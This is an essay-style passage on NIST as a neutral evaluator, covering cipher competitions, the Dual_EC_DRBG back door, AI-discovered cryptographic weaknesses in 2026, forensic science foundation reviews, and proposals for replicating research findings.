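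Every published score reveals a little about the hidden data, so secrecy alone will not keep the leaderboard accurate. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If a developer submitted 20 equally good versions with independent errors, the best score would be about 2.4 points too high on average, purely by luck. NIST limits how often a company can submit face recognition software, and AITE will need a similar rule or a regular supply of fresh data.

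If a company refuses to hand over its model and NIST tests it on the company's own servers, the company can record the questions. A data provider that also builds models would already know the test data it supplied. Outsiders cannot see the data, so they cannot check for either problem by repeating the evaluation and have to trust NIST.

### Open competitions for ciphers

Hidden data would be of little use for testing encryption. A cipher can encrypt and decrypt a billion messages correctly and still have a flaw that a mathematician could later find. NIST cannot estimate the likelihood of such a flaw from any sample of ordinary use. The best available evidence of security is that many capable people have tried to break the cipher and failed, and they can try only if they know how it works.

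NIST learned this partly from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the Bureau adopted in 1977. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. The designers kept their reasons secret, and many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. Some of the unexplained choices turned out to protect DES against an attack that academics published only around 1990. The real weakness was the publicly known key length of 56 bits, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a key in 56 hours.

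NIST held an open competition to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It announced its plan in 1997 and accepted 15 designs the next year. The designers had to publish their algorithms and explain their choices, and then attacked one another's work at public conferences. Cryptographers in the audience found a flaw in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, while its designers were presenting it. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists that included designs from IBM and RSA Laboratories. The best published attack on the full 128-bit version takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key, so the attack has no practical use.

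The competition gave each team a strong motive to test the other designs for flaws, and an outsider could become famous by breaking one. NIST still had to judge speed, simplicity and safety margins, but anybody could read the evidence and dispute NIST's reasoning.

NIST used the same approach to prepare for quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the two main ways to set up a secure connection online. It asked for replacements in 2016 and admitted 69 designs to the first round. Dustin Moody, who leads the work at NIST, said that every round had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*).

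The most dramatic failure was SIKE, which NIST advanced to a fourth round in July 2022. Two people using SIKE each take a secret path through a network of elliptic curves and arrive at a shared secret. For this to work, each must also publish where their path sends certain points. Later that July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium showed how to reconstruct a secret path from those points, using a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

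SIKE's underlying method had been public since 2011. A certifying body that tested it in 2021 would have found that it worked as described and that no known attack came close to breaking it. Researchers found the flaw during the competition, narrowly avoiding the need to replace SIKE across the internet. A method can survive a decade of attacks and still be unsafe, especially if few people have studied it or they lack the right mathematics. NIST protects against this mainly through variety. Of the three post-quantum standards it published in 2024, ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, depends on quite different mathematics.

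### Attacks found with AI in 2026

AI has added a new kind of attacker. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, the type behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It had shared the work two weeks earlier with a group of outside cryptographers. For a lattice of degree n and a fixed number of components, the running time grows as:

n^O(log n)

This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected for such a hard problem, so structured lattices may be weaker than they had thought. But the O notation leaves out constants that can be enormous. If they were all 1, a degree of 256, which both standards use, would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which is alarmingly few. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the real number of quantum operations is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰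 even for the smallest versions of the standards, which is more than any computer will ever perform.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also become stronger by adding components, not by increasing the degree, so the result is less relevant to them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations to keep using both and warned that replacing them in a rush would be riskier than the attack. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve, and urged NIST to standardise more varied designs even if they are less efficient.

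Other, more worrying findings remain secret. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have explained whether the weaknesses break any algorithm completely.

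Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are at risk. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA's guidance told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. These include P-256, a NIST-approved curve that secures much of the web. The guidance also accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary alternatives. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", probably by an attack that needs no quantum computer. Google then announced that from March 15, 2027, its Chrome browser would stop accepting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites, but did not explain why.

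This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and the NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), so the list may partly restate old policy. Still, the companies have confirmed real weaknesses in deployed cryptography, and P-256 is the NIST standard most likely to be affected.

The discoveries have already made NIST's plans out of date. In October 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out how users should move to the new algorithms. The report would disallow the older public-key algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). About five weeks later, NIST (2026) promised a faster timetable and expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards.

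### The random number generator with a hidden key

NIST's worst failure in cryptography involved Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm that had never been through an open competition. It generates random numbers, which encryption needs to make keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the messages. The NSA had promoted the algorithm, and in 2006 NIST published it in a standard as one of four ways to generate random numbers.

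The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on the elliptic curve P-256. Its flaw lies in how it uses these points and is unrelated to the weaknesses of 2026. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding that number from the original point and the result was, as far as the public knew, practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. In each step, it calculates the point sQ and outputs most of the digits of its x-coordinate. It then calculates sP and uses that point's x-coordinate as the next s.

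Some number d always exists for which P = dQ. Anyone given only P and Q would find it infeasible to calculate d, but whoever chose the points could have picked them so as to know it. That person could then do the following:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The output reveals all but 16 bits of sQ, so an attacker has at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Multiplying the correct point by d gives sP and therefore the next secret number. The attacker can then predict all of the generator's later output. Somebody without d sees nothing unusual, and no statistical test of the output would show whether anyone has d.

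NIST published the standard with the NSA's points, although its staff already had reason to be suspicious. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q had come from. A contractor working on the draft replied that it was in essence a public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

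In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, explained the possible back door at a cryptography conference, without accusing anyone of having built one. That November the security expert Bruce Schneier warned people not to use the generator, but NIST kept it in the standard. An appendix let users generate their own points, but products had to use the suspect published points to pass federal validation, which checked whether a product followed the standard.

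Dual_EC_DRBG was slow, and many cryptographers wrongly assumed that nobody used it. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of a 2006 standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. In December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. No public document proves that the NSA knew d, the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output, but there is no good innocent explanation for its refusal to generate the constant Q openly.

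People outside the NSA could also exploit the weakness. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different Q. Researchers discovered that in 2012 intruders had replaced that Q with their own. This probably let them decrypt customers' traffic. They needed to change little more than one constant because the rest of the back door was already there.

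### What neutrality requires

In 2014 NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to review what had gone wrong. They included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and the computer scientist Edward Felten. The experts found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and had failed to act on clear warnings. They recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

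NIST withdrew the generator and, in 2016, adopted a new process for cryptographic standards. It committed to publishing the comments it receives and its responses, documenting the NSA's contributions, and using open competitions where they made sense. But federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has far more cryptographers than NIST does.

NIST had no financial interest in Dual_EC_DRBG, and there is no evidence that its staff wanted a back door. Its independence from industry didn't help because the staff lacked the confidence or the authority to overrule the NSA, which knew more than they did and had a stake in the result. A neutral tester needs enough expertise to recognise bad advice, or a procedure that lets outsiders do so. Outsiders found the problem in 2007 because the algorithm was public, but NIST ignored them for six years because its procedure didn't require it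 to respond.

Competitions reduce this dependence but don't remove it. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein has accused NIST of miscalculating the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM and has sued it for records of its dealings with the NSA. NIST maintains that it made the decisions itself. Bernstein had an interest in the outcome because he worked on several rival post-quantum designs, but anyone can check his calculations and NIST's, whereas outsiders could not check the origin of Q.

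The secret findings of 2026 are harder for outsiders to judge. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST has said very little and that the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He wants NIST to speak for the government, and he wants outside cryptographers to get briefings they can discuss. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at future findings.

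Early secrecy is defensible, since publishing an attack on P-256 before websites have replaced it could help criminals and foreign spies. But if a codebreaking agency always saw attacks first, it could decide which flaws the public hears about. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has instead asked AI companies to share which systems they attacked, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent on each. NIST would need those records of failed attacks to judge how much confidence its standards deserve.

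## How NIST judged the scientific basis of forensic methods

NIST uses face recognition tests and cipher competitions to evaluate particular products. In forensic science, two advisory bodies asked it to judge whether a whole field can do what its practitioners say it can, which is closer to what people now want for research and AI. An examiner who testifies that a bullet came from the defendant's gun relies on the general claim that examiners can match bullets to guns with few errors. Courts accepted many such claims for decades, mostly because experienced examiners vouched for them.

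### The calls for an independent judge

In 2005 Congress authorised the National Academy of Sciences to study forensic science, and a committee of 17 published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in February 2009. *NIST Scientific Foundation Reviews* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the committee concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method researchers had rigorously shown could link evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. The committee received no evidence of a scientific basis for identifying one person, to the exclusion of all others, from a bitemark.

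The committee wanted Congress to create a National Institute of Forensic Science. It ruled out the Justice Department, whose main job is to enforce the law, because the institute would often have to question methods that prosecutors rely on. It decided that neither NIST nor the National Science Foundation had the experience or capacity to govern the whole field. The institute would have set rules for accrediting laboratories and certifying examiners, which goes well beyond NIST's usual work.

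Congress never created it. Instead, the Justice Department and NIST set up the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2013. The next year, NIST launched OSAC, a network of committees that helps develop written standards for forensic laboratories.

In September 2016 the commission and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) both proposed a narrower job for NIST, which would assess the evidence for forensic methods but not run the field. PCAST wanted the work to go to "a science agency which has no stake in the outcome". It asked for an annual public report from NIST and $4 million for the evaluations. In 2018 Congress provided $1 million.

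PCAST also made its own assessment, accepting a method as valid only if researchers had given examiners samples of known origin and counted their mistakes. Analysis of DNA from one person, or from simple mixtures of two, met this standard. So did fingerprint comparison, though with more false matches than many jurors would expect. Firearms examination did not meet the standard because PCAST found only one suitable study, and bitemark comparison fell far short of it.

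Prosecutors reacted angrily, and the National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of ignoring large bodies of research and usurping the courts' role. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on what evidence courts should admit. Other critics argued that PCAST was biased, that its definition of validity was too narrow, and that it should have given weight to examiners' experience.

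PCAST had treated the comparison of bullets or fingerprints as a branch of metrology. In January 2021 the Justice Department added the objection that examiners compare patterns by eye and form a judgment, and do not measure anything. If so, a measurement institute such as NIST has no special authority over them. But PCAST's main demand does not depend on whether examiners are measuring, because anyone can count how often they wrongly match samples of known origin.

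### How a foundation review works

NIST calls its assessments *scientific foundation reviews*. It chose DNA mixtures, bitemarks and firearms as pilots because they were different enough from one another to test the approach, and later added digital evidence. The first review, of DNA mixtures, began in September 2017.

A small team collects the published research on a method, along with interlaboratory comparisons, proficiency tests and laboratories' own validation studies. It then applies three criteria. Information is *retrievable* if outsiders can obtain it, ideally with the underlying data. To be *reliable*, a study should use enough samples with known answers and resemble real casework. Information is *respected* if other researchers have examined it and found it useful.

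The last criterion is the weakest, since a small field can cite its own papers for decades without testing them. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that people may also cite a paper only to illustrate a problem. They planned to rely on the reviewers' judgment rather than a rigid checklist.

NIST publishes each report as a draft, invites comments and posts them online before finalizing it. NIST does not tell courts what evidence to admit, and it does not comment on the reliability of evidence in any particular case.

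A member of the commission warned at the outset that anyone who knows a forensic method well enough to evaluate it probably has ties to the people who use it. NIST handled this problem differently in each of its two best-known reviews. John Butler, a DNA specialist who had run NIST's studies of forensic laboratories, led the DNA team. The team met regularly with 13 outside experts, including staff of the FBI and state police laboratories, but did not ask them to endorse its conclusions. Four people wrote the bitemark review, and none of them was a forensic dentist.

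### Bitemarks

Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues (2022) compiled 403 references for *Bitemark Analysis* and gave priority to those with experimental data. They looked for evidence that people's front teeth differ enough to identify a person, that skin records those differences accurately, and that examiners can read them correctly. They found too little evidence to support any of these three premises.

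Skin records bitemarks poorly because it stretches during the bite, then swells and heals. Two bites by the same person on the same victim can look different. Researchers have tried to study this by making bitemarks on cadavers, but those conditions are so controlled that the results may overstate examiners' accuracy. Examiners sometimes disagree even on whether an injury is a bitemark.

NIST received nine public comments and made only minor changes before it published the final version in March 2023. Three organisations of forensic dentists then replied jointly in AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*. They wrote that the field had stopped naming individual biters years earlier and that the notorious mistakes dated from the 1980s and 1990s. They thought NIST should have asked whether dentists can still answer easier questions, such as whether an adult or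 a child made a mark, or exclude suspects, which can protect innocent people.

They also blamed the review's broad conclusions on its authors' lack of expertise. This is only partly fair, because forensic dentists helped plan and attended a two-day workshop for the review in 2019, although NIST did not ask them to help write the review's conclusions. In their reply, the critics concede that nobody knows how accurately skin records a pattern, and that disagreement among examiners is a major issue. They are right that some easier tasks may be possible, but they cite no study that shows how often dentists get them right, and a wrong exclusion could let a guilty person go.

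### The mixture that misled most laboratories

DNA analysis has a much stronger scientific basis, but laboratories now test samples so small that they often contain DNA from several people. Analysts examine a set of locations where DNA varies in length. Each variant is called an *allele*, and a person normally has two at each location, one from each parent. If a sample contains four alleles at a location, they may come from two or more people, and nothing in the sample marks which alleles came from the same person.

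NIST tested how laboratories handle this in its MIX13 study. From August to December 2013, 108 laboratories, nearly all of them American, interpreted the same five invented cases. NIST sent them data files instead of physical samples, so differences in instruments could not affect the results. NIST knew whose DNA was in each mixture, so it could tell which answers were wrong. But in the comparisons of weights and steel blocks described earlier, the institutes had to calculate a reference value from their own results.

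In the first case, an even mixture of two people's DNA, every laboratory correctly included the suspect. Butler, Kline and Coble (2018), in *NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures*, report that two of the harder cases each had one suspect whose DNA was not in the mixture. In each of these cases, one laboratory wrongly included that suspect, with very weak statistics.

The fifth case concerned a ski mask found near a bank robbery. The mask carried equal amounts of DNA from four people, whom NIST had selected so that no location showed more than four alleles. Laboratories received the profiles of three suspects. Two of them, 5A and 5B, had contributed to the mixture. NIST had made up the profile of the third, 5C, from alleles that the four real contributors carried.

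| Conclusion about suspect 5C | Laboratories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the mixture (wrong) | 74 | 69% |
| Inconclusive | 27 | 25% |
| Excluded (correct) | 7 | 6% |

Most of the laboratories that included 5C used a statistic called the *combined probability of inclusion* (CPI). It is the share of the population whose alleles all appear somewhere in the mixture. If the alleles seen at one location have population frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, the share at that location is:

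(p₁ + p₂ + …)²

The analyst squares the sum of the allele frequencies at each location, because each person has two alleles, and then multiplies the results for all the locations. If the frequencies add up to 0.6 at each of 13 locations, the CPI is 0.36¹³, or about 1 in 590,000. The calculation doesn't account for whether the suspect's alleles fit together with those of the other contributors, even though such a figure sounds like strong evidence against anyone it includes. For 5C, laboratories reported figures from 1 in 9 to 1 in 344,000.

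One of the two testing kits gave laboratories a reason to exclude 5C, because it covered a location where he had an allele that was missing from the mask. Four of the 18 laboratories that used this kit's data excluded him, compared with three of the 90 that used the other kit's. The one laboratory that analysed the case with *probabilistic genotyping*, software that calculates how well different combinations of people explain the data, also correctly excluded him.

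Analysts in the same laboratory sometimes disagreed too. In one laboratory, ten people interpreted the mask independently, and five called it inconclusive, three excluded 5C and two included him. In another, all 25 analysts judged the mixture too complex to interpret. Good training can make analysts consistent, but consistent analysts can still be wrong, as in a third laboratory where all eight included 5C.

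MIX13 shows that most laboratories can agree on a wrong answer. If NIST had used the majority's answer in the ski mask case as its reference value, it would have wrongly concluded that an innocent man's DNA was on the mask and marked the seven correct laboratories as outliers. The 69% rate of wrong inclusions in that case can't be generalized to all complex mixtures, because NIST designed the case as a trap, using a combination of profiles that would be very rare. NIST also notes in *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) that some laboratories skipped the second review that a real case would get.

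### The DNA mixture review

Many laboratories have since switched to probabilistic genotyping, which reports a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability if an unknown person did instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) calls this software the best available tool but does not judge it reliable or unreliable in general. How well it works depends on the number of contributors, the amount of DNA from each and how many alleles they share. A laboratory therefore needs to test it on known samples as difficult as the one in the case. The review found that most proficiency tests were too easy and that laboratories had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge their performance.

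The review also warned that a likelihood ratio does not explain how the DNA got where it was found. Somebody can pick up another person's DNA in a handshake and leave it on an object the other person never touched.

The 2021 draft attracted 63 sets of comments, according to NIST (2024), and the final version was more cautious in places. The authors dropped "reliability" from the title of the main chapter. They explained that they could not assess the overall reliability of likelihood ratios because no single true ratio exists for a sample, so nobody can check whether a reported one is accurate. This concedes too much, because researchers can still test whether the ratios are right on average by running the software on people known not to have contributed to the sample. If the software works properly, no more than one in 1,000 of them should get a ratio of 1,000 or more. The review mentions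 such tests, but researchers need detailed data from laboratories to carry them out.

Several laboratories offered to show NIST their validation studies in private. NIST refused, because readers would then have had to trust the NIST authors who had seen the data instead of trusting the laboratory. NIST's own face recognition tests are less open, but publishing the test photographs would spoil those tests, which is not a risk with a finished validation study.

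NIST completed its review of digital evidence in 2022 and its review of DNA mixtures in December 2024. It has also started reviews of footwear impressions and of how examiners report their opinions, the latter described in NIST's *Communicating Forensic Findings* (2025). It announced a firearms review in 2016, and its list of reviews still describes that study as future work, but the list is out of date about the DNA report and may be out of date about firearms too. PCAST had hoped for a report every year.

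### What laboratories and courts did

MIX13 probably did more to change laboratories' work than either review. Most participants attended a meeting in November 2013 where NIST revealed the correct answers, so they could see their own mistakes privately. Butler, Kline and Coble believe the results helped push American laboratories towards probabilistic genotyping, and report that some now test their analysts regularly on mixtures. They are judging the influence of their own study, and companies were also promoting the software. Still, a laboratory would find it hard to defend a method after using it to implicate the wrong man. Outsiders did not get a full account until the journal article appeared in August 2018.

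The DNA review had some effect even as a draft. Several validation studies became public during the comment period or soon after, and in 2022 a testing company began offering a proficiency test for probabilistic genotyping. But nobody could require laboratories to publish their data, and at the end of 2024 Butler and colleagues still considered the public record too limited.

The bitemark review had a more direct effect. *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023) recounts that OSAC soon acted on it by barring its forensic dentistry committee from writing standards on how to recognise, compare or identify bitemarks. The dentists' organisations objected that such standards could have helped examiners to agree. The review's call for better research seems to have had less success. NIST published a request for studies that cites the review, and whoever filled it in knew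 of no unpublished research that might meet the need.

OSAC could have given all the reviews this effect. In 2016 the national commission recommended that OSAC approve standards only for methods whose merit NIST or another independent scientific body had established, but OSAC never adopted the rule. Under it, a finding of "not enough data" would have automatically kept a method off OSAC's list.

Courts are free to ignore NIST, and they have reacted unevenly to outside reviews of forensic science. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's Supreme Court drew on the 2009 and 2016 reports when it ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told jurors without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. PCAST's 2016 report was not binding, but it prompted the judges and lawyers who draft the federal rules of evidence to reexamine expert testimony. This contributed to a revised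 rule, which is binding and took effect in December 2023, seven years after the report. The revised rule emphasizes that whoever calls an expert must show that the testimony is probably reliable, and the accompanying note says forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty.

Old convictions are harder to undo. In 1985 an Alabama jury convicted Charles McCrory of murdering his wife after a dentist, Richard Souviron, testified that McCrory's teeth had left marks on her arm. Souviron later withdrew that testimony, and in 2017 he co-wrote an article conceding that bitemark comparison lacks a sound scientific basis. Alabama's courts still refused McCrory a new trial. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2024, more than a year after NIST finished its bitemark review. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with that decision but expressed serious concerns about the case, and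 suggested that legislatures create a way to challenge convictions based on discredited science.

Texas had passed such a law in 2013. A jury had convicted Steven Chaney of murder in 1987, partly on bitemark testimony. He used the law to have his conviction overturned in 2018, four years before NIST published a draft on bitemarks.

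## Whether research findings could be verified in the same way

NIST's forensic reviews assessed other people's published studies. Many scientists and policy analysts want someone to also repeat important studies to see whether the results hold. The argument for giving this job to a neutral institute is that many published findings fail when repeated, that researchers seldom check old findings because journals and funders reward new ones, and that a body with no stake in the outcome could choose the studies, repeat them and publish whatever it found. The evidence for the first two claims is strong, but nobody has yet shown that a neutral body can do this work on a large scale.

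### How often findings fail

The most detailed evidence from laboratory science comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. From 2013 to 2020, the non-profit Center for Open Science and the company Science Exchange tried to repeat key experiments from 53 influential papers published from 2010 to 2012. They completed detailed plans, called Registered Reports, for 29 papers. The journal eLife had experts review each plan before the experiments began and invited the original researchers to take part in the review. It asked reviewers of the finished studies to ignore whether the results matched the originals.

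The team completed 50 experiments, which tested 158 effects, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) found that the median size of the positive effects was 85% smaller than in the original papers. No single test of success suits every experiment, so they applied five tests to the 112 effects with suitable data, and 51 (46%) passed at least three. These included 39 of the 97 claims that something had an effect and 12 of the 15 claims of no effect. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had earlier reported even lower success rates, 25% and 11%, but published very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them.

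The best evidence in the social sciences comes from SCORE, a DARPA-funded project with 865 researchers that published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) used new data to test 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 for only 1%. The typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples do not explain the failures. Some decline was inevitable, though, because the team chose only positive results, and chance inflates some of these.

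SCORE also reanalysed the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When researchers repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got at least approximately the same result for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each chose a reasonable method, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. Only 2% pointed the opposite way, so analyses that disagreed usually weakened the original conclusion rather than reversing it.

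### Why so few researchers check

IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) cites studies of economics, psychology and health science in which only 0.1% to 0.5% of published papers were replications. Journals also prefer positive results. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, with 152 ordinary articles. The main results were negative 56% of the time in the Registered Reports and 4% in the ordinary articles. Researchers may submit riskier ideas as Registered Reports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

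The cancer project also found that papers seldom contain what a second laboratory needs. Its team planned to repeat 193 experiments, but could not design a full protocol for any of them without asking the original researchers for details. The researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32%. One laboratory agreed to share a plasmid, a ring of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made its own. Of the 76 experiments the team started, 51 needed changes to the reviewed protocol, and the team made all the necessary changes for only 21 of those. It finished about a quarter of the experiments it had planned, and a completed study took 197 weeks on average.

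Companies give NIST their face recognition software because buyers want to see how it scores, but a scientist with a famous paper gains little from a successful replication and could lose a lot from a failed one. An institute modelled on NIST would therefore need help from funders, which could require grant recipients to deposit their protocols, data and materials.

### What exists and what people propose

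The Institute for Replication, which the economist Abel Brodeur founded in Canada, runs relatively cheap checks. Its volunteers mostly reanalyse the data behind papers in economics and political science, often at one-day events called Replication Games. IFP assessed 110 of the institute's reports and found that about 3.5% completely overturned a paper's conclusions and a further 16.5% greatly weakened them.

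The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research, started more cautiously. In 2024 it offered to pay a contract laboratory up to $50,000 to repeat a study. The Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* pointed out that applicants had to provide the methods and materials, so in practice they could only submit their own work. Few people would volunteer a result they doubted. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026) lists eight replication projects by one contractor among the outcomes of the agency's earlier efforts. A later competition asked for ideas about what to replicate and how, and NIH (2026) announced the winners on May 13, 2026.

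That month NIH also asked its advisory council to approve a much larger programme, *R3PEATS* (2026), which would cost $161.71 million over five years, including $74.4 million for four replication centres. An earlier version, presented in January, set aside $100 million for the centres. Each centre would specialise in certain methods, spend a year planning and then repeat studies that outside scientists had suggested. It would help set the thresholds for success and failure before each experiment. The rest of the money would pay for training, coordination and tests of whether universities and journals can reward careful work. The awards depend on available funds.

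The plan is weaker on neutrality. A committee of outside experts would review the proposed replications, but the institutions that win the awards would nominate its members and NIH would approve them. Those institutions would therefore help choose who decides on their projects, and NIH, which funded much of the original research, would influence which parts of it get tested.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Promoting reproducible research to maximize the benefits of government investments in science* recommends that NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) spend a steady share of their funds on third-party replications. It also suggests that NSF run a pilot with the Institute for Replication and pick some of the studies at random. Random selection would give an unbiased estimate of how often findings fail to replicate, but it would spend a lot of money on papers that few people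 read. IFP would rather let scientists vote, or offer bounties, for the studies they most want repeated.

All of these plans would pay existing laboratories rather than use a single national one. This makes sense because no one institute could have the staff and equipment for everything from mouse surgery to opinion surveys.

Measurement institutes have argued for a role in making research more reproducible. In 2018 NPL hosted a workshop on reproducibility, where the director of BIPM gave a talk titled "Reproducibility Is Our Business". Hanisch, Gilmore and Plant (2019), in *Improving Reproducibility in Research*, report a consensus that the institutes are "uniquely placed" to help because of their expertise and impartiality. The participants were not neutral, since 38 of the 63 worked for metrology laboratories. But one speaker cited an estimate that faulty biological reagents and reference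 materials account for 36% of irreproducible preclinical research, and the institutes know how to make better ones. They could also organise interlaboratory comparisons for widely used methods. This work would prevent some failures without requiring NIST to judge individual papers.

### A court instead of a laboratory

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed a different kind of institution for decisions that governments have to make while scientists still disagree. A panel of impartial scientists would hear both sides and rule on the facts. This became known as the "science court". In 1976 a task force that he chaired worked out a procedure. Expert advocates for each side would list their factual claims, and any claim that the other side accepted would stand. The advocates would cross-examine each other about the remaining claims in front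 of judges from neighbouring fields, who would then publish their conclusions without recommending a policy.

A science court could consider questions that no laboratory can answer by repeating a study, such as what caused a past epidemic. It would also give knowledgeable opponents a reason to look for flaws, as NIST's cipher competitions do. A hearing produces no new data, however. If all the published studies share a bias, a good advocate might expose it, but the judges still would not know what a sound study would have found.

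People in a dispute also tend to disagree about which questions are factual and which of them matter. In 1977 Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers who were fighting a high-voltage power line, but the farmers and the power companies never agreed on the terms. The federal government never tried one either.

### Two results and no reference value

A food laboratory can check whether its lead measurements are right by testing certified milk powder. A replication institute would have no such reference material, only an original result and a new one. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) concluded that science has no standard way to decide whether two results agree. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 criteria on the SCORE replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

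SCORE's median figures can illustrate the problem. Suppose that an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people found 0.10. Statisticians compare correlations by converting each one to a quantity z, whose standard uncertainty depends only on the number of people, n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

u(z) = 1 / √(n − 3)

The original study found a correlation of 0.255 ± 0.070 and the replication found 0.100 ± 0.043, where the ± values are standard uncertainties. The replication's result is more than two standard uncertainties above zero, so it is statistically significant and counts as a success by the usual criterion. It also passes, narrowly, on the Eₙ score that metrologists use to compare laboratories, which is 0.155 / (2√(0.070² + 0.043²)), or about 0.94, against a limit of 1. But the original correlation lies outside the replication's 95% range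 of 0.02 to 0.18, so the replication failed by that criterion.

An institute could address this by choosing its criterion before the experiment, as NIH plans to do, and by publishing the size and uncertainty of the effect along with the verdict. Physicists do not know the true value of the gravitational constant either, but they still learn from comparing measurements. The difference is that they agree on what they are measuring and list their sources of error. *How measurement science can improve confidence in research results* (Plant, Becker and colleagues, 2018) recommends that researchers in other fields make similar lists. It acknowledges that the method is easier to apply to measuring lead in water than to experiments on cells and animals, where scientists are still working out how to calculate the uncertainty.

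### Lost skill and changed conditions

When a replication fails, the original researchers often say that the second team lacked their skill or changed something important. They are sometimes right. Hanisch and colleagues mention a study in which mice and rats showed less pain when a man, but not a woman, was handling them. Few people would have thought to record the handler's sex. Social conditions change too. Tyner and colleagues ask whether someone repeating a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on what the original researchers were trying to show.

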